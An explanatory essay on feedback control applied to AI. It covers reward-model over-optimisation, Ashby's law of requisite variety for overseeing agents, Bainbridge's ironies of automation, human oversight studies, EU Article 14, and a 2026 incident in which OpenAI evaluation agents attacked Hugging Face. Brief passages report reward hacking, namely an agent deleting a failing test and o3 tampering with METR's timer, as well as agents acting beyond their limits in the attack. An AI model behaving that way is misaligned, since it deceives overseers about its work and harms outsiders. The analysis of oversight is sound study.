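When training ends, the loop opens, so human feedback no longer adjusts the model, and it keeps the behavior it has learned. An engineer might similarly use a thermostat for a week to find a good fixed setting for a heating valve, then remove the thermostat. The setting works while the weather stays much the same. A language model also tends to answer well when questions resemble those in training, but nothing in the finished model corrects its answers to unfamiliar ones.

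"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) gives the example of a snake that aims before it strikes and cannot adjust on the way. A model whose training has ended is similar. A user can complain and get a better answer, but the complaint changes only the text the model is working from, not the model itself. The company can close the loop by collecting new comparisons and training the model again, which takes weeks or months.

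Programmers have built faster loops around trained models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that edits a program, runs its tests, reads the results and tries again. The model stays fixed, but each result is added to its input. This loop is closer than RLHF to the negative feedback described in 1943, because the number of failing tests measures the distance from a goal of zero, and the loop can stop when it gets there.

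### A loop with a faulty sensor

A control loop with a faulty sensor brings the sensor's reading to the goal while the real quantity misses it. The cruise control with the faulty speed sensor, for example, always kept the car five miles an hour too fast.

A faulty reward model can do more damage because its errors vary from answer to answer and training pushes the language model towards high scores. If the longer answers in the comparisons were usually better, the reward model may learn to give points for length. The language model can then raise its score by writing answers far longer than any that people compared. The longer the answers get, the less reliably the score measures their quality. Researchers call it over-optimisation when more training against a measure makes the real result worse.

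Random errors alone would not make quality fall as the score rises. Suppose that true scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the reward model adds independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 0.25. An answer that the model scores at 2 then has an average true score of 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6. Wiener's filter discounted a noisy reading by the same fraction. The true score is lower than the model's score, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Quality falls only if the errors have a pattern that training can exploit.

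### Over-optimisation measured

The best-known measurement is now dated, since it used models much smaller than current ones. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people. They replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers kept a tenth of these for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could see the true result of optimising against a smaller model.

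They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n*. In best-of-*n*, a language model writes *n* answers and the one the smaller reward model scores highest is kept. Like reinforcement learning, this moves the distribution of answers away from that of the starting model, by a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-*n* the average gold score followed:

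gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully with *n* up to 60,000. For example, if *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At 60,000 answers, the score falls to 0.66.

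One of their examples was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Smaller model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten answers to choose from, the smaller model picked the right one, but with a hundred it picked the tornado. Gao and colleagues warned that single questions do not follow the average curve, and this question does not follow it. The question also shows a limit of the experiment. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which most people would not do, so even a high gold score does not guarantee an answer that people want.

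In these experiments, the penalty for drifting made training stop closer to the starting model but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues likened it to stopping training early, and cautioned that other settings might give a different result. Using four times as many distinct comparisons clearly improved the gold score, while going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. In the control loop, the penalty limits how far the system can follow a faulty sensor, and new comparisons make the sensor more accurate.

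The problem also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods in experiments judged by GPT-4. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, and correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

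### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how the result depends on the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained smaller ones with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and, for each smaller model, looked for the number of answers at which best-of-*n* gave the highest true score.

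This peak grew only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, that formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. If the curve continued, repeating the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted the same results almost as well, at 99.0%, and under that formula the same improvement would take 150 million.

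Their theory also implies that a better sensor lets the loop safely push harder. The useful amount of drift grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 nats more drift. Beyond that limit, more drift brings no benefit and may do harm. The theory assumes that true scores follow a bell curve, but the scores in the experiment did so only roughly. Aouad and colleagues left using human judges and training a language model against the scores to future work.

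### AI judges and automatic checks

Developers can also replace the human judges with a language model. In this method, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls "AI feedback", the model selects the preferable of two results, and a reward model learns from its selections. The experiments of 2022 and 2026 in effect test this method, since a model supplied all their labels. They are therefore weaker evidence about human judges, but direct evidence about how training can exploit a reward model that imitates an AI judge.

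An AI judge can label far more pairs than people can, so a sensor trained on its labels can match the judge more closely, but the judge itself may not match people's preferences. By Wiener's rule that no operation on a message increases its information on average, the judge's labels cannot contain more information about what people want than the judge has already learned from its training and instructions.

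For some tasks, a program can check the result, such as by testing whether code runs correctly. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* combines such checks with a reward model and a drift penalty in a single reward. A check applies the same rule every time, so it avoids the disagreements between contractors. But it covers only what its author thought to test, and a model that can change its surroundings may be able to change the check too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that deletes a failing test so that all the remaining tests pass, and OpenAI's o3 did something similar when it interfered with METR's timer. Like Wiener's dispatcher who hears only "done", a user who sees only "all tests passed" cannot tell from the message whether the agent repaired the program or removed the test.

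## How much a regulator must know and be able to do

Wiener argued in 1960 that a person needs both information and the means to act to stop a machine. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) had already stated a limit on what any regulator can achieve with a given amount of each.

In Ashby's account, a disturbance is anything that threatens to push an important quantity out of its acceptable range, as cold weather does to the temperature of a room. The regulator responds, and the disturbance and the response together determine the outcome. The variety of each is the number of distinct states it can take. A good regulator keeps the variety of the disturbances from reaching the outcomes. Ashby imagined testing two heated water baths for a day before buying one. He would choose the bath whose temperature record gave him no clue about the draughts and cold objects it had been exposed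 to.

### The table game

Ashby presented regulation as a game. One player picks a row of a table, the regulator sees the choice and picks a column, and the entry where the row and column meet is the outcome. In the version below, the weather cools a room by 1 to 9 degrees, and the heating has three settings, which add 2, 5 or 8 degrees. The entries show how far above or below the target temperature the room ends up.

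| Cooling by the weather | Heating adds 2 | Heating adds 5 | Heating adds 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +4 | +7 |
| 2 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| 3 | −1 | +2 | +5 |
| 4 | −2 | +1 | +4 |
| 5 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| 6 | −4 | −1 | +2 |
| 7 | −5 | −2 | +1 |
| 8 | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| 9 | −7 | −4 | −1 |

If the heating stays on one setting, nine kinds of weather produce nine temperatures. If the regulator uses the lowest setting for 1 to 3 degrees of cooling, the middle one for 4 to 6 and the highest for 7 to 9, the room is always one degree too warm, exactly right or one degree too cold. No rule can leave fewer than these three outcomes, because the nine entries in each column are all different. An outcome can therefore appear at most once per column and at most three times in the whole table, so nine rows need at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes.

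Ashby usually measured variety by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

outcome variety ≥ disturbance variety − response variety

Here log₂ 9 − log₂ 3 = log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "variety can destroy variety". He pointed out that it does not depend on experiment, since it concerns only the possible arrangements of entries in a table. People can still misapply it by assuming a table that does not match the real situation.

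Three outcomes is only a lower limit. Ashby's own table also had nine rows and three columns, but the best possible play leaves five outcomes, partly because one row has the same entry in every column and no other row contains that entry. The law also concerns only the number of outcomes, not how good they are. If the heating could add only 0, 1 or 2 degrees, a regulator could again reduce the outcomes to three, but the room would be 1, 4 or 7 degrees too cold. Ashby recognised that a regulator has to keep outcomes within a range that is both narrow and desired.

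### When many disturbances have the same effect

The bound assumes that the regulator sees each disturbance before it responds, and that no column contains the same outcome twice. The second assumption often fails. For example, a builder might insulate the room so that the three mildest kinds of weather all cool it by 2 degrees, the next three by 5 and the last three by 8. Each heating setting then has only three possible results, and the same three settings can hold the room exactly at the chosen temperature.

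If every outcome occurs *k* times in each column, the bound becomes:

outcome variety ≥ disturbance variety − log₂ *k* − response variety

With *k* = 3, this gives 3.17 − 1.58 − 1.58, or zero bits, so only one outcome is possible. Insulation blocks disturbances without responding to them, like the tortoise's shell in Ashby's example. He contrasted the tortoise with an unarmoured fencer, who has to watch his opponent and parry every thrust.

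A regulator that relies on parrying needs information as well as responses. Ashby wrote that its capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its "capacity as a channel of communication". In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of what he would need to follow every movement. Better intelligence alone would not give him complete control, because he can dictate only 500 bits a minute for 12 hours, or 360,000 bits a day.

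### The homeostat

Ashby had already built a machine that demonstrated regulation, the homeostat, which he had working by 1948. According to Drack and Pouvreau (2015), in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, he had earlier tried to define adaptive behaviour in animals in terms of stable equilibrium. The homeostat gave that idea a physical form.

Ashby's homeostat had four units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side. The magnet's position determined the current that its unit sent to the other three units and back to itself. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The new setting changed how the unit reacted to the currents. If the magnet still did not return, the switch moved again. When Ashby reversed a connection or tied two magnets together,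 the switches kept moving until all four magnets settled near the centre.

The homeostat showed that a machine can find a stable arrangement that nobody chose in advance. Its four switches had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, or 18.6 bits of variety. This variety helped it cope with changes that Ashby had not planned for, but only if at least one combination was stable and the switches reached it in reasonable time. The machine also reacted only after a magnet had strayed, so it could correct errors but not prevent them.

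### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) asked whether a regulator has to model what it regulates. They measured success by the Shannon entropy of the outcomes, or their average uncertainty, and called a regulator optimal if it minimized that entropy.

Their proof starts with a regulator that does not always respond in the same way to the same state of the system. In one kind of weather, for example, it might sometimes pick a setting that leads to one outcome and sometimes a setting that leads to another. Using one setting more often and the other less, so that the probabilities of the two outcomes become more unequal, lowers the entropy. All the settings an optimal regulator uses in a given kind of weather must therefore lead to the same outcome. Discarding all but one of them makes the regulator simpler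 without changing the result, so the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one response for each state of the system.

In the room, that regulator is the rule that assigns each of the nine kinds of weather to one of three settings. In the theorem, "model" means only this rule. The proof does not establish that a good regulator must contain a description of how the system works, though people who know only the title may think it must. A thermostat switches on or off according to the room's temperature, so its response is a function of the room's state, but nothing in it describes the walls or the boiler. If the insulation were so good that the weather made no difference, a heater stuck on one setting would also count as a model of the weather.

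Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, and called these unnecessarily complex. An example is a heater that chooses at random between two settings with the same effect. Their measure of success is also odd, because it counts a heater that always leaves the room exactly 15 degrees too cold as optimal. The outcome never varies, so its entropy is zero. The measure omits Ashby's earlier requirement that the outcomes be the desired ones.

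Conant and Ashby made a useful distinction between two kinds of regulator. An error-controlled regulator, such as an ordinary thermostat, responds only after the temperature has changed, so it cannot keep the temperature perfectly constant. A cause-controlled regulator senses the disturbance itself. For example, when a stream of ice-cold air hits a cow, the cow's brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold before the blood cools.

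In a remark quoted on the page of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth called the 1970 paper's claim "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. A reader noted in a comment on Wentworth's essay *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the mathematician John Baez also doubted whether the paper proved what it set out to prove.

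Wentworth's repair replaces low entropy with high expected utility, a measure of how good the outcomes are, and gives the regulator only partial information. The regulator must also store what it has learned before it finds out which task it will face. If two observations make different states of the system likely, and the possible tasks are varied enough, at least one task requires a different response to each observation, so the regulator's memory has to keep the two distinct. In effect the memory then records how probable each state of the system is, which is much closer to the usual idea of a model. But the result requires a wide range of possible tasks, so it does not cover a thermostat, which has only one.

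Researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated creatures and robots, have produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. Their theorem applies more widely than the original, but the model is part of the observer's description and may be trivial, so the theorem does not show that engineers would find a model inside the regulator.

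### Can one audit match a group of AI agents?

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) applied Ashby's law to companies that run groups of AI agents. Janssen argued that a single audit is the wrong kind of safeguard to rely on alone, because it happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. He described this as an application of the law, not a proof.

Janssen's claim is right about an audit that approves agents and leaves them free to do harm, but it does not apply to an audit that also restricts what they can do. If ten agents each choose among eight actions at every step, they have 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations. That is 30 bits of variety, against 1 bit for an auditor who can only approve or reject. This difference seems to support Janssen, but rejected agents do not run, so all the combinations lead to the same outcome. Because the outcomes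 in the "reject" column repeat, the simple form of the law does not apply, and a one-bit response is enough to prevent any harm. If the auditor approves the agents and nobody checks them again, the response to every later event is the same, so harmful behaviour affects the outcome unless something else blocks it.

The figure of 30 bits also overstates the overseer's task, because only some differences in behaviour require different responses. If the aim is to keep customer data inside the company, and only one of the eight actions sends data out, the overseer needs to know only whether each agent is taking that action. This takes at most 10 bits per step, and a filter that holds every outgoing message could do the job.

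Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, repeated the claim about audits and proposed a test for oversight:

human variety × gain ≥ agent variety

The gain comes from tools that sort cases, summarise them and pass on only the exceptions. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to block deployment if the condition fails, but they introduced it without measured values for any of its three terms. They concluded that unaided human oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially", because the variety of agents grows while human variety is fixed. This does not follow from Ashby's law of requisite variety alone, since many of the agents' added behaviours may need no separate response.

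Another of their conditions is always met. It requires the overseer's variety to be at least as large as the agents' variety minus the uncertainty about the agents that remains once the overseer's responses are known. That difference is the information the responses carry about the agents, which can never exceed the variety of the responses, so even an overseer who approved or rejected by tossing a coin would meet the condition.

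Counting the responses available to a regulator can also be misleading. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes what a regulator can do from what it will do, and applies Ashby's law to what it will do. For example, a reviewer who has 20 options but always clicks "approve" has a variety of one.

Wiener's warning about irrevocable actions also applies to AI agents that can make payments or change a live database. For these agents, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests having a person confirm high-impact actions first, or providing a way to undo them.

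### What researchers have measured

Janssen used the law qualitatively, so he did not measure the variety of any agents. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much an overseer's performance depends on what it can see, which is a narrower part of the problem. Their overseers were language models that judged text written by other models.

One question was about how much people typically pay to build an extra storey onto a home. The model that answered it replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price range per square foot.

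Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On one benchmark, they averaged the share of faulty items each judge flagged and the share of correct items it left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. The best judge scored 0.587 without the source material, while the worst scored 0.775 with it. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its ability to find errors. This supports counting only the differences that matter to the decision.

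Revising answers using an uninformed judge's reports could make them worse. In a test of following instructions, a system's first answers met 84% of the requirements. After it revised them using reports from a judge that had not seen the task, they met only 70%. They met 87% when the system was simply told to revise them, and 90% when it was given an exact list of its failures.

A judge that sees only the output cannot detect a contradiction with a passage it has never seen. Kumar and colleagues called such a judge an error-controlled regulator, but an error-controlled regulator such as a thermostat measures its error. The judge lacks information, and Ashby's limit on communication applies more directly to that problem.

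The experiments support the general idea that a regulator needs the right information, but most of the quantitative predictions drawn from the theory failed. Before the experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable claims. They tested 81, and 32 met the numerical standard set in advance. The experiments concerned judgments of individual outputs, so they do not measure the variety of a group of agents.

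### Limiting the agents instead

Reducing the number of actions available to agents can satisfy the law, and so can giving the overseer more responses. If each of the ten agents loses four of its eight actions, their combined variety falls from 30 bits to 20. Without restricting the agents, the overseer would need 1,024 times as many responses to lower the bound by the same 10 bits. Telukunta and colleagues count limits on agents' access to tools as this kind of reduction in variety.

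According to Ashby, when a regulator is too small for its task, one can accept lower standards, enlarge the regulator, or discover that the disturbances are less varied than they seemed. He was thinking mainly of systems such as diseases and economies, whose patterns a regulator has to discover. The designers of an AI system can impose limits themselves. They can also make many actions lead to the same outcome, for example by running agents in a test environment and discarding the results, which protects the outside world as a shell protects a tortoise.

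Such limits help only if they hold and if they rule out the harmful actions. An agent that loses seven of its eight tools can still do nearly everything it could before if the remaining tool can run any program.

The two methods also differ in how much choice they leave people. Ashby noted that a perfect regulator gives complete control to whoever sets its target. If the heating can compensate for any weather, the occupant can choose 18 degrees today and 21 tomorrow. Very thick walls might keep the same room at 12 degrees all year, but nobody could choose a different temperature. Similarly, agents with few permitted actions are easier to oversee but can do less of what their users want.

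## Human supervision of automatic systems

Engineers before and during the Second World War described a machine's operator as part of its control loop. By the 1980s, many operators sat outside the loop and watched a computer run it. This gave them more responsibility for processes they took little part in, and researchers soon asked whether anyone could do the job well.

### From operator to supervisor

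In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan (2020) looked back from about 1985 to trace the change. Arnold Tustin in Britain published an early model of the human operator in 1944, and three Americans published another in 1947. Both models described how people controlled tanks and aircraft, using the same kinds of equations that engineers used for machines. Later models predicted an operator's responses with 95% accuracy, though only in well-defined tasks.

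In 1965 Duane McRuer and his colleagues found that people adapt to whatever they control, so that the person and the machine together behave in much the same way even when the machine changes. If a car's steering becomes twice as sensitive, for example, the driver soon turns the wheel half as far. Engineers therefore had to model the person and the machine together rather than the person alone.

Sheridan divided the later history into six stages:

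1. The operator handles the task directly.
2. The operator works through displays and controls.
3. A computer improves the displays and carries out commands, but without sensing the results.
4. The computer answers the operator's questions, runs simulations and, for short periods, closes the loop with its own sensors.
5. One computer helps the operator plan and monitor, while a second runs the task at a distant site.
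6. One person supervises several such processes.

Sheridan called the later stages supervisory control. The person sets goals and limits, and a computer runs the inner loop of sensing, comparing and acting.

A system that T. L. Brooks developed at MIT in the late 1970s shows the two loops. It controlled a remote arm of the kind used under water, and one of its programs removed a nut from a bolt. The operator placed the hand on the nut once and recorded the position. The computer then made the hand grip the nut, give it half a turn and pull. If the resistance exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm moved back, let go and started again. The operator chose the task, and the computer used the force reading to determine when to stop turning.

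The operator could take over at any time by moving a control stick or pressing a stop button. By then the computer had moved the arm but not the stick, so their positions no longer matched and the operator could not simply carry on from where the computer had stopped.

### Ten levels and three roles

People at the time often spoke as if a system was either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of ten levels instead:

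| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to the point of handing the job to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
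| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

If the person does nothing, the system does not act at level 5 but does at level 6. From level 7 on, he learns of the action only afterwards, and from level 8 he may not learn of it at all.

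The scale therefore combines who chooses the action with whether the system reports back, although the two can vary independently. A payment program, for example, could require approval for every transfer and never report whether the money arrived. Critics also complained that the scale did not help designers choose a level, but Sheridan and Verplank had not intended it for that.

Writers today more often distinguish three roles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person "in the loop" who approves each decision, a person "on the loop" who monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person "over the loop" who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The first role corresponds to level 5 and the second roughly to level 6. The third has no single place on the scale because it concerns goals more than individual actions.

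Suppose an AI agent prepares 600 payments a day and a person needs two minutes to check each. In an eight-hour day, the person can check 240 of them.

- If he must approve each payment, the other 360 wait.
- If he monitors the payments and can stop them, the other 360 go out unchecked.
- If he only sets the goals, he checks no individual payments. He might cap each one at $500 and review the totals once a week, in which case the agent could misdirect up to $2.1 million before the first review.

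If a manager requires a person to approve every payment and allows no backlog, that person has 48 seconds for each one. The person still formally approves each payment, but has too little time to make the check that gave the approval its value.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why such jobs are hard. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft.

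Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" starts with the designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove him. The operator is still left with all the tasks that the designer can't work out how to automate. In practice, he has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that decline without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target, like the overcorrecting heating unit described earlier. Bainbridge argued that a skilled operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may have become inexperienced. Such an operator may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators take over only when something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual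 even though lack of practice has weakened their skills.

Knowledge of the process fades in the same way. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would never acquire.

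An operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over at once has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

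A good controller can also hide the fault it is compensating for. Suppose a boiler is slowly failing. The thermostat runs it for 10 hours a day, then 16, then 24, and the room stays at 20 degrees throughout. The temperature starts to fall only when running the boiler constantly no longer provides enough heat. Someone watching the thermometer would see no problem until then, but could have noticed it much earlier from the running time. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to look for unusual movements in the variables they control.

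The most basic difficulty is checking the computer's decisions. A company installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so the person supervising it cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. He can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge asked on what basis he could do that if his judgement was not good enough to make the decisions himself.

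She suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. They could also learn general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

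Bainbridge did not measure how quickly skills decline or how often takeovers fail. Her argument applies when an operator has to take over. She recommended letting a process shut itself down where it can do so cheaply and safely. The operator's lack of practice matters much less in those cases than in systems that cannot be switched off, such as an aircraft in flight, where it matters most.

She also pointed out that assigning people and machines the tasks each does best, as Licklider had, does nothing to keep the people competent. Taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

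### Experiments on people working with AI

The largest older body of evidence is about people who make decisions with advice from an AI system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

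They expressed every difference in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' *g*. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The average conceals a large split. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Three tasks from one set of experiments used the same design, and two of them show the contrast:

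| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The combined score equals the AI's score plus the errors people correct, minus the right answers they spoil. For every 100 hotel reviews, people spoiled four more answers than they corrected. For every 100 birds, they corrected 17 more than they spoiled, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Their hypothesis fits Bainbridge's concern about a monitor who is worse at the job than the machine.

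Those experiments mostly predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reported a similar pattern when they looked only at generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

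Dividing a task into parts for the person and parts for the AI was associated with better results. Explanations from the AI were also associated with better results, at least relative to people working alone, although they had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Both findings are exploratory, because experiments with these features may also have differed in other ways. Fewer than one in ten results included a test of the AI alone, so the finding about joint performance is based on a small part of the evidence.

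These figures measure average performance, but oversight is often meant to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a reviewer spoils 20 good decisions out of 1,000, at a cost of $10 each, and stops one that would have cost $10,000. He lowers average accuracy but saves a net $9,800. The two analyses therefore don't show that removing the reviewer would be safer.

Another weakness of human supervision is that people can check a system less carefully because it is usually right, and so miss its errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites 1999 experiments in which people doing flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation. It also cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

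Even an attentive reviewer can correct only the errors that reach him. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a small study of AI in public services, raises this point about how organisations select outputs for review. If a reviewer catches 90% of the errors he sees, but only 40% of all errors reach him, he catches 36% of the total. If he caught every error he saw, this would rise to 40%. Sending him 80% of all errors instead would raise it to 72%, provided that the extra work did not make him less careful. The study did not test how well reviewers perform, and it covered only one task and one model.

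There is even less evidence about people who supervise AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. A participant who labels a hotel review can see the whole problem at once, whereas a programmer who supervises an agent may have to reconstruct several hours of its work before he can judge whether it was right.

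### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
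- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a company can often choose monitoring instead. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. A separate article requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

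These duties cover several of Bainbridge's points, including the need to understand the system and the danger of trusting it too much. They do less to keep overseers in practice. A company can train an overseer once and give him a stop button, but he may lose the ability to recognise when to press it. Article 14 also sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch, so complying with it does not prove that the oversight works.

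The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include Article 14. They will become enforceable on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery. Telukunta and colleagues give the old date, August 2026.

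### Nine days in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows how slowly information about AI agents can reach the people responsible for them. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). An independent investigation by METR, published the same month, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the start |
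|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | 38 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run | 48 |

OpenAI moved to contain the agents on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Feedback this late can change what the company does next, but it can't limit the attack. Even a perfect stop button would not have helped without earlier information, which is the problem of speed that Wiener described in 1960.

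Hugging Face may have noticed the attack before announcing it, so its own detection took at most five days. The nine days include tracing the attack to its source, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Still, the agents were OpenAI's own, and OpenAI connected them to the attack four days after the public knew about it.

Article 14 would probably not have applied even if it had been in force, because it concerns high-risk systems in use and these agents were in an internal evaluation. An agent can evidently harm outsiders before its developer releases it.

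### What it means to lose control

Whether OpenAI "lost control" in July depends on the definition. Wiener understood control as using communication and feedback to steer a system towards a goal. Engineering textbooks define it as adjusting an input to make an output behave as desired. By either definition, OpenAI lost control of the agents for at least as long as they were attacking another company without being corrected.

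Most definitions of AI loss of control resemble one quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with possibly catastrophic results. The paper proposes a broader definition based on control as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does.

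The two definitions can give different answers. If people flood a court with evidence forged by AI, every AI system involved may be doing exactly what its user asked, so nobody has lost control of a machine in the engineering sense. But the court has lost control in the broader sense, because it can no longer reliably reach sound verdicts. Under the broader definition, control is also relative to a person or group and to a level of goals. In July, for example, Hugging Face lost control over access to its own systems, but that does not mean it lost control of its business or that humanity lost control of AI.

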